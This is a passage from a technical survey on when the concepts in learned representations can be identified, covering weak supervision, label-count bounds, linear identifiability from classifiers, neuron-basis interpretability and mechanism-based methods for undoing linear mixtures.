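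A hundred labelled examples can settle what no number of unlabelled ones could. In the proof's example, a spot of size 0.9 and brightness 0.5 has the normal values (1.282, 0), and the mixed features put it at (0.906, 0.906). If we know that the features are some rotation of the true factors, we can work out from this one labelled picture that the angle is 45 degrees. If the features might also be a mirror image, we would need a second picture. With d factors, d labelled pictures are enough, as long as their normal values point in sufficiently different directions.

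But rotations are only some of the possible rivals. One could turn the centre of the round cloud of points by one angle and its outer parts by another, and the cloud would look the same. A labelled picture then reveals the angle only at its own distance from the centre, so no finite number of labels can exclude every rival of this kind unless we assume that the angle changes gradually. The number of labels needed therefore depends on how many rivals other assumptions have already excluded. The success with 100 examples is evidence that the networks' own biases had excluded most of them on these datasets, but they may not do so on others.

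### Pairs and comparisons

Some attributes are hard to label. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) points out that collecting pictures of different people wearing the same glasses is easier than defining labels for styles of glasses. The paper works out what this weaker supervision guarantees by splitting disentanglement into two properties. A feature is consistent with an attribute such as size if the size never changes while the feature stays fixed. It is restricted to size if changing the feature alone changes nothing except the size. A feature that disentangles size has both properties.

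| What a person supplies for one factor | What this guarantees for its feature |
|---|---|
| The factor's value in each example | Consistent |
| Pairs of examples known to share the factor | Consistent |
| For each pair of examples, which has more of the factor | Consistent |
| Pairs of examples known to differ only in the factor | Restricted |

These guarantees assume that the observation determines every factor and that the model reproduces the data and the added information exactly.

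Even labelling one factor in every example is not enough to isolate it. Suppose every spot is labelled with its size but not its brightness. A model could use size as its first feature and the fractional part of size plus brightness as its second, so that 0.9 and 0.5 give 0.4. This second feature is uniform and independent of size, just as brightness is, so the model fits the labelled data perfectly. But raising the first feature by 0.1 while holding the second fixed also changes the brightness. The model can still be used to read off size, but it would mislead someone who changes the first feature to see what effect size has.

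If people supply one of these kinds of help for every factor, full disentanglement follows. The models that Shu and colleagues trained this way scored consistently well. They also found that the two properties usually went together even when the supervision guaranteed only one of them. They attribute this to the models' bias, and suspect that this bias has led other researchers to overestimate how much their labels contributed. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement by Pairwise Similarities* (Chen and Batmanghelich, 2019) used a similar kind of help, in which a person says whether, or how much, two examples are alike in one respect. This substantially improved disentanglement.

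*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that needs no annotation. It uses pairs of examples in which some factors have changed and others have not, but nobody has to say which. Two nearby frames from a video of a robot arm might be such a pair. The table for the spot of light shows why this helps. When only the brightness rose from 0.5 to 0.9, both mixed coordinates changed. If we know that exactly one factor changes in each pair, the mixed coordinates can't be the factors.

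The general theorem assumes that the factors are independent and continuous, that the generator is smooth and invertible, and that the same known number of factors changes in every pair. For each factor, there must also be a nonzero probability that it is the only one left unchanged in both of two randomly drawn pairs. Any model that reproduces the distribution of pairs then recovers every factor, up to order and a one-to-one rescaling. The condition on unchanged factors is demanding if read literally. With ten factors and one change per pair, each pair leaves nine factors unchanged, so any two pairs share at least eight unchanged factors. At least five factors would have to change in each pair to meet the condition. One could probably relax it by comparing more than two pairs at a time.

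In practice, training worked better when fewer factors changed between the two pictures in a pair. The algorithm doesn't need to be given the number of changed factors. It compares the encodings of the two pictures, treats the latent variables that differ least as shared, and forces those to take a common value. On five datasets, models trained this way clearly outperformed unsupervised ones, and they remained competitive even when the researchers used full labels to choose the best unsupervised models. The error in reconstructing the paired pictures also helped identify good runs, which it had not done in the unsupervised experiment. Older methods that treated the annotation as complete did worse when the researchers named only one of several changed factors per pair.

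The researchers made these pairs by changing known factors. In a real video, which attributes change separately depends on the scene. If the spot comes from the moving torch, its size and brightness always change together, so pairs of frames provide no basis for separating them. No one has to supply labels, but someone does have to find a source of pairs in which the attributes of interest sometimes change separately.

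### Side variables and selected examples

Another option is to record a side variable for each example. In *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018) suggest using the time of the observation, the recent history of a series or any other available information. Class labels can also work, as can many things that data collectors already record. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* builds a side variable into a variational autoencoder called iVAE. The model assumes that the factors are independent among examples with the same value of the side variable, but that their distributions change with that value.

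Suppose the side variable is the day each picture was taken, and that size and brightness are independent and normally distributed, each with variance 1 on Monday. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives two coordinates that are also independent, so we can't tell from Monday's pictures which pair is right. On Tuesday, the variance of size is 4 and that of brightness is still 1. The rotated coordinates now each have variance 2.5 and their covariance is 1.5, which gives a correlation of 0.6, so we can reject them because they are no longer independent. But if both variances had risen to 4, the rotated coordinates would have been independent on both days, so a side variable helps only if it affects different factors differently.

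The guarantee can also be weaker than it sounds. *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling* (2022) describes the result as recovery up to a linear transformation, under sufficient conditions. Like a guarantee up to a rotation, this is too weak for naming individual features. Recovering them up to order and scale requires further conditions.

People can also supply sets of examples chosen for a concept, such as a folder of pictures with stripes. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran et al., 2024), also known as *From Causal to Concept-Based Representation Learning*, proves that concepts can be recovered from sufficiently diverse sets of this kind. The person has to decide which examples belong in each set, but doesn't need to measure anything or label the other factors.

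Suppose activations are a linear function of size and brightness, and someone collects pictures of large spots without regard to brightness. These pictures have a higher average size than ordinary pictures but the same average brightness, so the difference between the two sets' average activations is the effect of size alone. But if the person tends to choose bright pictures, and average brightness rises half as much as average size, the direction of that difference will be off by about 27 degrees when measured in terms of the factors. The unselected pictures cannot reveal this mistake. Several sets chosen with different accidental preferences would make it easier to notice.

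### How many labels are still needed

Pairs and side variables can at best deliver factors in an unknown order and on an unknown scale. Somebody still has to work out which feature is the size. Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025), in *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, calculate how many labelled examples this last step takes. They assume that each concept corresponds to exactly one feature, and they fit each concept from all the features with a method that favours using only one. The following number of examples is sufficient:

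n ≥ 64c²σ² (p + √(8p log(d/δ)) + 8 log(d/δ)) / E²

Here d is the number of concepts, δ is the accepted chance of a wrong match, σ is the noise level in the labels, and p is the number of terms in the conversion from feature to concept. E is the largest error allowed in the fitted coefficients and must be at most half the size of the true coefficients. The value of c grows with the correlation between features.

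The number of concepts appears only inside a logarithm. If each conversion is a simple rescaling and we accept a 5% chance of error, the expression in brackets is about 50 for ten concepts and 89 for a thousand, so a hundred times as many concepts require fewer than twice as many examples. But each example then needs a thousand annotations instead of ten, so the total number of annotations grows almost 180-fold.

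The formula is less useful for estimating how many examples are needed. The proof requires the correlation between any two features to be below 1/14, or about 0.07, a limit that related concepts will often exceed. Even with correlations of at most half that limit, and with σ equal to E, the formula gives about 63,000 examples for ten concepts. Far fewer were enough in the experiments, which also included more strongly correlated features. The table shows how often the linear version of the method matched a concept to the wrong feature. The last column gives the share of the variance in the true factors that the matched features explained.

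| Data and source of the features | 10 examples | 20 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | Variance explained at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial time series, DMS-VAE | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 77% |
| Artificial time series, iVAE | 56% | 41% | 20% | 2% | 0% | 28% |
| Images of 3D objects, CITRIS-VAE | 49% | 34% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| Images of 3D objects, iVAE | 45% | 24% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 48% |

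On the same time series, 20 labelled examples were enough for the features from one method, while those from another still led to a few errors with 1,000. The number of labels needed therefore depends on how good the features already are. More labels at this stage cannot make up for poor features. With 10,000 examples, Fokkema and colleagues matched every iVAE feature for the time series to the right concept, but the features explained only 28% of the variance in the concepts. Replacing the linear fit with a neural network raised this only to 31%.

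## What a trained network adds to the data

The impossibility theorem applies to someone who has only raw observations. A researcher who looks for concepts in a trained network has more information. The network has usually learned from task labels, and the researcher can trace every step from an activation to an output. Task labels such as "zebra" carry information that the theorem's premises exclude, even though they aren't concept labels.

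### Class labels leave only linear mixtures

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, studied networks that end in a linear classifier. Let f(x) be the activation just before the output, and let w(y) be the list of weights for class y. The network takes the inner product of the two for each class and converts the results into probabilities:

p(y | x) = exp(w(y) · f(x)) / Σₖ exp(w(k) · f(x))

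Most image classifiers end this way, and language models such as GPT-2 do too. A language model's "classes" are the tokens (words or pieces of words) that could come next.

Now take two networks that give the same probabilities for every input, and write f′ and w′ for the activations and weights of the second. The ratio between the probabilities of any two classes a and b must be the same in both. The sums in the denominators cancel, and taking logarithms gives

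(w(a) − w(b)) · f(x) = (w′(a) − w′(b)) · f′(x)

If an activation has M numbers, M such equations are enough to work out f(x) from f′(x), as long as the differences between class weights point in M independent directions. The equations are linear, so f(x) = T f′(x) for one fixed, invertible matrix T. The rival factors in the impossibility proof generally involved nonlinear conversions to normally distributed values and back, and two networks with the same outputs cannot differ in that way at this layer.

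The proof needs at least M + 1 classes for a network with M numbers at its last layer. The usual ImageNet set of photographs has 1,000 classes, which is enough when the last layer has 768 numbers. It is not enough for ResNet-50, a common image classifier whose last layer has 2,048. At most 999 independent directions in that layer can affect the class probabilities, so at least 1,049 remain undetermined. GPT-2 meets the requirement because it chooses among about 50,000 tokens. But the guarantee covers only the last layer, and people often look for concepts in the middle of a network.

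Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. The different models' last-layer representations were much closer to being linear transformations of each other than their representations at three earlier layers were. This fits the theory but doesn't test it directly, because the four models differ in size and don't make identical predictions.

The remaining matrix T is a serious obstacle to naming features. Suppose a network's last layer holds the size s and brightness b of the spot of light, and its score for the class "lamp" is 2s + b. A second network could hold s + b and s − b instead and compute the same score as 1.5(s + b) + 0.5(s − b). With similar changes for the other classes, the two networks would give identical outputs for every picture.

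Roeder and colleagues compare one network with another, so their result concerns agreement between runs. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, compare a network with the true factors. They assume that the factors form a list z of length 1, which is a point on a sphere. Each class c has a centre v(c) on the same sphere, and its members scatter evenly around it:

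p(z | c) ∝ exp(κ v(c) · z)

The number κ sets how tightly the factors cluster around their centres. The centres must also spread out in every direction, and the generator must be continuous and turn different factors into different observations. Under these conditions, if a network reaches the minimum of cross-entropy, the standard training objective for classifiers, its last layer is a linear function of the factors.

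The previous proof shows why, with the true factors in place of the second network. If all classes are equally common, then by Bayes' rule the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities of classes a and b is κ(v(a) − v(b)) · z. A perfectly trained network gives the true probabilities, so this logarithm must also equal (w(a) − w(b)) · f(x).

The class label acts here as a side variable, like the date of a photograph. It helps only with factors that distinguish classes. If the classes were "small", "medium" and "large", their centres would not differ in brightness, and nothing would tie brightness to the activations. Even when every condition holds, rotating the factors and all the class centres together leaves every inner product between them unchanged. The rotated factors satisfy the same assumptions, so these assumptions cannot single out individual factors.

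Reizinger and colleagues tested the result on artificial data with 100 classes. A linear function of the activations explained 99.8% of the variance in the factors when there were five, 97.2% when there were ten and 82.1% when there were twenty. With five factors and very tight classes, it explained only 65.5%. They also trained networks to recognise an object's category, but not its size or position, and checked whether the activations contained these other factors. For pictures of simple 3D shapes, the best linear estimate of the object's size correlated 0.99 with the true size, compared with 0.21 for an estimate from raw pixels. For photographs of a robot arm, the correlations for horizontal and vertical position were 0.83 and 0.71, compared with 0.14 and 0.44 from raw pixels.

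However, the researchers used the true sizes and positions to fit those linear functions. The results suggest that a simple probe will often work if somebody supplies labels, but they don't provide a way to find the direction for size without them. Training on classes makes the remaining task finite. Before that, no number of labels could exclude every curved alternative. If a concept is exactly a linear function of an activation with 512 numbers, 512 sufficiently varied examples with accurate values for the concept determine its direction. Additional assumptions, such as independence or sparsity, may also make it possible to undo the mixture.

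Reizinger and colleagues prove a similar result for a task without human labels, in which each picture is its own class and the network must recognise altered copies of it. But their theory assumes that the altered copies of a picture vary in the same way as other members of its class. Whoever chooses the alterations therefore needs to know which changes preserve the class, and this choice supplies some of the missing information.

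### The classifier as indirect supervision

Yeh and colleagues make use of the rest of the network as well. They want a set of concepts that is sufficient for the network's decisions, and they measure this with a completeness score. One first computes the scores of every input for the chosen concepts and throws away the original activations. A function g, called the readout here, then tries to turn these scores back into activations, which go through the remaining layers of the network. The completeness score is

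η = (A − r) / (N − r)

where A is the accuracy with the best possible readout, N is the accuracy of the original network and r is the accuracy of random guessing. A value of 0 means that the concepts are no better than guessing, and 1 means that they preserve the network's full accuracy. For a classifier of film reviews with an accuracy of 90%, Yeh and colleagues found four concepts with a completeness of 0.97. If guessing is right half the time, the four scores alone gave an accuracy of about 89%.

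The completeness score describes a whole set of concepts, and adding up the contributions of single concepts doesn't produce it. Yeh and colleagues illustrate this with XOR, a rule that outputs "yes" when an odd number of its on-off inputs are on. Suppose a network applies this rule to m independent concepts, each present half the time. Knowing all but one of them still leaves both answers equally likely, so the completeness is 0. Adding the last concept raises it to 1. Yeh and colleagues point out that TCAV might miss such concepts because its measure of importance relies on a linear approximation.

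The completeness score doesn't favour the original m concepts, even though they are called the true ones. Suppose the activation is the list of m on-off values. The single direction that weights every value equally gives a feature proportional to the number of concepts present. The output depends only on whether that number is odd or even, so this one feature is enough to determine the output and has a completeness of 1, even though it doesn't reveal which concepts are present.

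The problem is general. Put the scores for an input into a list s, and multiply them by any invertible matrix B to get new scores Bs. For every readout g of the old scores, there is a readout of the new ones that first multiplies by B⁻¹ and then applies g. The two produce the same activations and therefore the same outputs:

g(B⁻¹(Bs)) = g(s)

The best accuracy is therefore the same, and so is the completeness. This is true even when the readout is the small network with 500 hidden units that Yeh and colleagues use, because its first layer can absorb B⁻¹ into its weights. With plain inner products as scores, we can use completeness to identify which space of directions is sufficient for the classifier, but not to choose axes within that space.

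Yeh and colleagues apply a threshold to the inner products, which turns low scores into zeros. Suppose the threshold is 0.2 and two images have scores of (0, 0.5) and (0.25, 0.25) for two perpendicular concepts. The threshold leaves these scores unchanged. If we rotate the directions by 45 degrees, the scores become (0.354, −0.354) and (0.354, 0), and the threshold turns both into (0.354, 0), so the readout receives the same input for both images. For other images, the rotated directions would preserve a distinction that the original ones lose. The threshold therefore makes some directions better than others. The best ones put the information useful to the classifier into large positive scores, but they need not match a person's concepts.

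The training objective includes two further preferences, which Yeh and colleagues add to make the concepts coherent:

R = λ₁ × (average similarity between a concept and its closest patches) − λ₂ × (average similarity between different concepts)

The first term favours directions surrounded by very similar image patches or phrases, and the second favours directions that are far apart. These are reasonable guesses about what a concept looks like, but they can be wrong. For example, brown hair and black hair tend to have related directions, which the second term would push apart.

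In a test with known answers, the method worked very well. Yeh and colleagues generated images with up to 15 kinds of shape in random colours and trained a network on 15 yes-or-no questions about them. The answers depended only on the first five shapes; one question was whether exactly one of shapes 2 and 3 was present. Each discovery method then had to find five concepts. Eight people judged each method by looking at the ten closest image patches for each concept and picking the shape the patches had in common. The last column shows how well the directions separated patches with a relevant shape from patches without it.

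| Method | Relevant shapes found, out of 5 | Automatic score |
|---|---|---|
| ACE, with square patches | 3.0 | 0.741 |
| ACE, with image segments | 2.75 | not reported |
| Principal component analysis | 3.875 | 0.876 |
| k-means clustering | 3.75 | 0.864 |
| Yeh and colleagues' method | 5.0 | 0.98 |

The conditions were favourable because the shapes occupied separate places in the image, which suits a preference for coherent patches, and the method was given the right number of concepts. The 15 questions were also different combinations of the same five shapes, so the classifier's training labels contained a lot of information about them. One question was whether shape 3 was present. The result is good evidence that a classifier can guide discovery when the task depends on recognisable parts of an image. A network trained on a single yes-or-no question would provide much less guidance, because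 its final score is already a complete "concept" even though it explains nothing.

Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, show how much measures of faithfulness depend on the readout. They took a ResNet-50 that classified objects and built a perfect explanation of its last step from the classifier's own weights. They then randomised the importance of each concept, and after that the concept directions too. The score from a sound measure should fall at each stage. But with a trained readout modelled on that of Yeh and colleagues, the reconstructed outputs had the same top class as the network for 9.0% of images with the perfect explanation and 97.6% with the completely random one.

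The readout in this experiment reconstructs each class's output from that class's own concepts, whereas Yeh and colleagues feed all the scores into a single readout, so the figures do not directly test the original measure. Completeness is also defined by the best possible readout, and the trained readout evidently fell far short of that for the perfect explanation. But in practice, researchers can only report what a trained readout achieves, and here that was close to meaningless.

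Kumar and Ahuja propose replacing the trained readout with a sum of the concept scores, weighted by each concept's stated importance. They argue that people have to connect an explanation to the output in their heads, and can't carry out the calculations of a hidden neural network. In their benchmark of seven discovery methods, even the best, a sparse autoencoder, assigned about 20% of the probability to the wrong classes on average. Yeh and colleagues' method assigned 88%, although its importance values measure contributions to completeness and were not meant to be weights in a sum.

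A simple readout is a stricter test, but it doesn't solve the problem of mixtures. In the lamp example, size (s) and brightness (b) with weights 2 and 1 reproduce the score exactly, and so do the mixtures s + b and s − b with weights 1.5 and 0.5, so both explanations are faithful.

### Individual neurons

A linear classifier treats all directions alike because it uses activations only through weighted sums. Many layers inside the network don't treat all directions alike, because they apply a nonlinear function to each number separately, such as max(0, u), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The units that apply this function are called neurons.

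If two neurons have inputs (1, −1), the ReLU function, which sets negative inputs to zero, turns them into (1, 0). If we first rotate the inputs by 45 degrees, we get (1.414, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead. A rotation therefore can't be undone after the function is applied, although it can in the linear case. Reordering the neurons or multiplying their inputs by positive numbers can still be undone. The network therefore determines one set of axes, which researchers can find without labels, a dictionary or assumptions about concepts.

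For years, most researchers thought these axes meant nothing to people. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron turned out "not to be a natural unit for human understanding", because many neurons respond to seemingly unrelated inputs, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that networks with fewer neurons than concepts to represent use the same neurons for unrelated concepts.

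In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers, including himself, had misread the evidence. Almost none of the last-layer neurons had seemed interpretable in InceptionV1, the image network from the cat example. He found that 99 to 100% of them were interpretable after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. In smaller versions of the network, neurons covered broader concepts, such as cars in general rather than particular kinds of car, but did not mix unrelated ones.

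Cammarata looked at the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activations separately in the language model Qwen3-32B. He estimates that roughly 90% of these sides have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. He says the figures depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one thing. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then also responded to "do it yourself". This history explains the combination, but someone who saw only the finished neuron might not think of it as a single concept.

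Other recent work reaches similar conclusions. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a language model's computation as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, also concluded that neurons are sparse and that people can describe them briefly. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons contribute to a model's output, not only what activates them, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

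One of their examples is a neuron that adds the name "John" in response to two unrelated kinds of prompt, those about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and those about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron seems to mix computer security and the Bible if one looks only at its inputs, but its output has one obvious meaning. An earlier automatic description of its inputs didn't mention John. So even when the network fixes the feature, the feature's name can depend on whether one looks at its inputs or its output.

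Sceptics of the essay also have a point. *MIT Technology Review*, as summarised by *Media Monitor* (2026), reported that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. The number of neurons is also a problem, because a person who understood every one could still struggle to follow a single prediction. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. The share falls with model size, from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family, but the largest Gemma 3 model still needs about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.

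If Cammarata is right, researchers no longer need to choose among linear mixtures at the layers where neurons operate, because the neurons already provide a set that people can usually interpret. This would be a major success for discovery without concept labels, and compatible with the theorem, because the nonlinear functions and the training process are inductive biases. But it wouldn't guarantee a neuron for any particular concept someone cares about. In a follow-up, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons to detect harmful text. These generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

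### Several explanations can pass the same causal test

Researchers can also intervene in a network, which they can't do with a fixed collection of photographs. They can change a feature, run the rest of the network and see whether the output changes as their explanation predicts. This exposes features that accompany a decision without affecting it, but more than one explanation may still fit the results.

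A small network can use two neurons to detect whether exactly one of two concepts, stripes and an indoor scene, is present in an image. The first neuron counts the concepts present, giving 0, 1 or 2. The second is 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. The output is the first minus twice the second, which is 1 when exactly one concept is present and 0 otherwise. Other pairs of features can describe the same two numbers. For example, "at least one" is the first neuron minus the second. The table shows three descriptions and what happens when we set the feature "both" to 0 for an image with both concepts and keep the other feature fixed.

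| Features | Rule for the output | Output after removing "both" |
|---|---|---|
| Count; both | Count − 2 × both | 2 |
| At least one; both | At least one − both | 1 |
| Exactly one; both | Exactly one | 0 |

The output for this image was originally 0. "Both" has a large effect according to the first description and none according to the third. Each description correctly predicts the network's response to every change in its own features. They disagree about the effect of "both" because keeping the other feature fixed means something different in each. Squires and Ravikumar, citing Méloux and colleagues (2025), raise the same difficulty for concept extraction, where the same change to a concept becomes a different change to the activations if two runs return different features.

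The neurons would support the first description, but someone explaining the network might prefer the second or third, which are equally easy to understand. Removing "both" while the count stays at 2 also creates an activation that no image could produce. Kumar and Ahuja object to deletion tests partly for this reason, since a network's behaviour in such states may have little to do with how it handles real inputs. Testing only states that real images produce would avoid this problem but leave less evidence for choosing between the descriptions, because all three rules give the same outputs for real images.

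## Independence and separate effects as substitutes for labels

Class labels can determine a network's last layer up to a linear mixture of the factors, but people still can't name the mixed features. To separate the factors without concept labels, researchers have to assume something about how the factors vary, for example that they are independent, or about how they act, for example that each one changes a different part of the picture.

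### Combining two kinds of assumption

Squires and Ravikumar give a general rule for working out how much such assumptions achieve. Their models, as before, combine a distribution of concepts with a mixing rule. Take some transformation of the concepts, such as swapping two of them or replacing them by their sum and difference. The assumptions about the distribution permit this transformation if it turns one allowed distribution into another. The assumptions about mixing permit it if one allowed mixing rule, applied to the transformed concepts, gives the same activations as another allowed rule applied to the original ones. According to their intersection theorem, the concepts are identifiable if

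T(Q) ∩ T(K) ⊆ G

Here T(Q) is the set of transformations that the assumptions about the distribution permit, T(K) is the set that the assumptions about mixing permit, and G is the set of harmless changes, such as reordering. Any remaining ambiguity must come from a transformation in both T(Q) and T(K).

When mixing involves no noise and two models predict the same activations, we can start from the concepts in one model, mix them into an activation, and work back to the concepts in the other. This transformation connects two allowed distributions and two allowed mixing rules, so it belongs to both sets. The theorem also covers noisy mixing, provided the noise enters in the same known way in every model, a condition that excludes the earlier pair of a noisy and a one-to-one model.

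The table applies the rule to the earlier case of a spot of light with independent, uniform size and brightness and a linear generator.

| Transformation of size and brightness | Are the results independent? | Is the generator still linear? |
|---|---|---|
| Swap them | Yes | Yes |
| Rotate them by 45 degrees | No | Yes |
| Convert to normal values, rotate, convert back | Yes | No |

Only the swap passes both tests, and it is harmless. The plain rotation would also pass if the factors were normally distributed, and the last transformation would pass if the generators were unrestricted, as in the impossibility proof.

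### Four ways to undo a linear mixture

Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, study trained networks. They assume that the activation e is a linear mixture of the factors z, e = Dz, where D is an unknown invertible matrix and there are as many factors as numbers in the activation. A discovery method picks a matrix M and returns the features Me. It succeeds if the features match the factors one to one, apart from order and scale. They give four sets of conditions that guarantee success.

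Principal component analysis (PCA), the method that returned the sum and difference of the two lamps, looks for perpendicular directions whose scores are uncorrelated. It recovers the factors if they are uncorrelated, have unequal variances and lie along perpendicular directions in activation space. To see why the variances matter, take two uncorrelated factors with variances v₁ and v₂ and rotate them by an angle θ. The covariance of the new coordinates is

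(v₁ − v₂) sin θ cos θ

If the variances differ, the rotated coordinates are uncorrelated only when θ is a multiple of 90 degrees, which at most reorders the factors and changes their signs. If the variances are equal, the coordinates are uncorrelated for every rotation. Leemann and colleagues think a real network is rather unlikely to store its factors along perpendicular directions.

Independent component analysis (ICA) allows the directions to form any angles, but it requires the factors to be fully independent, with at most one of them normal. It works because a mixture of independent variables is closer to normal than the variables themselves. For example, excess kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are, is 0 for a normal variable, −1.2 for a uniform one, and −0.6 for the sum of two independent uniform factors with equal variances. An algorithm can therefore find the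 factors by looking for the directions whose scores are furthest from normal. If two factors are normal, all their mixtures are normal too, so the algorithm cannot distinguish those factors from their mixtures.

Disjoint mechanism analysis assumes that a small change in one factor affects different pixels from a small change in any other. A bird's head, wings and legs, for example, usually occupy separate parts of a photograph, and their positions can vary between photographs. The method makes no assumption about the distribution of the factors, so they can depend on each other in any way.

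Researchers can't observe these effects directly because they don't have the generator. But they can calculate the network's gradients, which measure how much each number in the activation changes when a pixel changes slightly. Leemann and colleagues assume that the network is "lazy", meaning that it responds only to changes in the picture that the factors could have produced. A feature that measures only the head then has nonzero gradients only at pixels that depend on the head. A feature that mixes the head and the wings has nonzero gradients in both areas, so its gradients must overlap with those of at least one other feature. The method therefore searches for a set of features whose gradients don't overlap.

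Independent mechanism analysis is more permissive. It uses the criterion of perpendicular effects that Gresele and colleagues proposed, so two factors can change the same pixels as long as the products of their effects, summed over all pixels, equal zero. But it also requires a pair of pictures between which the strengths of the factors' effects change by different ratios.

The reason is the same as for unequal variances in PCA. Suppose two features have perpendicular gradients at each of two pictures, and we rescale the features so that both gradients have length 1 at the first picture. Any rotation of the features keeps the gradients perpendicular there. At the second picture the gradients have lengths a and b, and after a rotation by θ their inner product is (a² − b²) sin θ cos θ. If a and b differ, requiring the gradients to be perpendicular at both pictures excludes every rotation that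 mixes the features.

Leemann and colleagues illustrate a failure of this condition with a sky that one could divide into left and right halves or equally well into upper and lower halves. The example is a little loose, since no combination of brightening the left and right halves will brighten only the upper half. A stricter alternative to the left and right halves would be the brightness of the whole sky and the difference in brightness between left and right. These features also have perpendicular effects, so if both halves always respond equally strongly, independent mechanism analysis can't distinguish the correct description from the other. Disjoint mechanism analysis would select the left and right halves, because the two alternative features both depend on the entire sky.

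### How well the methods work

Leemann and colleagues first tested the two new methods on artificial pictures that met or broke particular conditions. One dataset showed four bars. Three changed from black to white, and the fourth moved up and down. The effects never overlapped but were equally strong, and only disjoint mechanism analysis recovered the factors. Another dataset showed a single bar that changed in colour, width and vertical position. The effects overlapped but were perpendicular and varied in strength, and only independent mechanism analysis succeeded. The theory predicted both results.

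A harder test used Shapes3D, a set of computer-drawn scenes of an object in a room, which vary in six factors. The researchers trained four kinds of variational autoencoder on versions of the data in which two factors, such as floor and background colour, were correlated. They measured alignment with a score from 0 to 1 that is highest when each feature predicts exactly one factor and vice versa.

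Disjoint mechanism analysis gave the best alignment in 11 of the 12 combinations of four kinds of model and three correlated pairs. In those 11, its gains over the model's own coordinates ranged from 2% to 29% (the largest was from 0.497 to 0.641). In the remaining case it lowered the score by 22%. PCA made every model worse. The scenes only roughly satisfy the assumption of separate effects, so the method evidently tolerates some violation of it.

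The two new methods were less successful with real photographs of a robot arm. One of them had the best score in seven of 12 combinations, but the differences were mostly small, and the models' own coordinates were best in the other five. No score exceeded 0.383. The autoencoders had reproduced the arm and the object it held only as a blur, and Leemann and colleagues suspect that the activations lacked the necessary information, which no choice of directions can supply.

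Another experiment used a classifier trained on Shapes3D to distinguish eight classes, which depended on four yes-or-no factors. The classifier's activations had six dimensions. The next table shows the alignment scores for different strengths of correlation between two of the col, our factors, where s is the typical size of the difference between the two. A smaller s means a stronger correlation.

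| Method | No correlation | s = 0.2 | s = 0.15 | s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network's own coordinates | 0.286 | 0.247 | 0.244 | 0.238 |
| PCA | 0.343 | 0.373 | 0.376 | 0.238 |
| ICA | 0.652 | 0.311 | 0.309 | 0.409 |
| Independent mechanisms | 0.266 | 0.333 | 0.302 | 0.295 |
| Disjoint mechanisms | 0.369 | 0.392 | 0.411 | 0.435 |

Without correlation, ICA scored far higher than the other methods, probably because training on classes gathers the activations into clusters, which are very far from normally distributed. This is encouraging for attempts to undo the linear mixture that class labels leave behind. But at s = 0.2, the score for ICA fell from 0.652 to 0.311, while disjoint mechanism analysis went from 0.369 to 0.392. The latter method's scores were stable but low, and its lead over PCA at s = 0.2 is smaller than the standard error of the PCA score. ICA partly recovered at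 s = 0.1. Leemann and colleagues attribute this to the two colours being so closely linked by then that they behave almost as a single factor, which is independent of the rest.

The last experiment used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species and a ResNet-50 classifier with activations of 512 numbers. The photographs weren't generated from known factor values, so the researchers couldn't compute an alignment score. The dataset includes 312 annotated attributes, such as wing colour, and the researchers matched each discovered feature to the attribute with the highest rank correlation across species.

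One feature found by disjoint mechanism analysis ordered the birds from black to white. The method's features generally matched the attributes better than those of PCA and ICA, which did little better than random directions. However, this comparison only tests whether a feature resembles an attribute that annotators chose to record, which doesn't establish that the feature is a factor. The comparison with random directions is important because, with 312 attributes to choose from, even a random direction will match one of them to some extent.

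### From curved mixtures to linear ones

All four guarantees begin with activations that are a linear mixture of the factors. Horan, Richardson and Weiss (2021), in *When is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?*, start from the pictures themselves, where the mixing is usually curved. They assume local isometry, which means that a small change of size ε in the factors always changes the picture by ε. If J is the table of slopes of the pixels with respect to the factors, the condition is

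J(z)ᵀ J(z) = I

The factors' effects must be perpendicular, as in independent mechanism analysis, and equally strong everywhere. For example, moving a white square slightly to the right on a black background changes its left and right edges, while moving it slightly upwards changes its top and bottom edges. The size of the change doesn't depend on where the square is.

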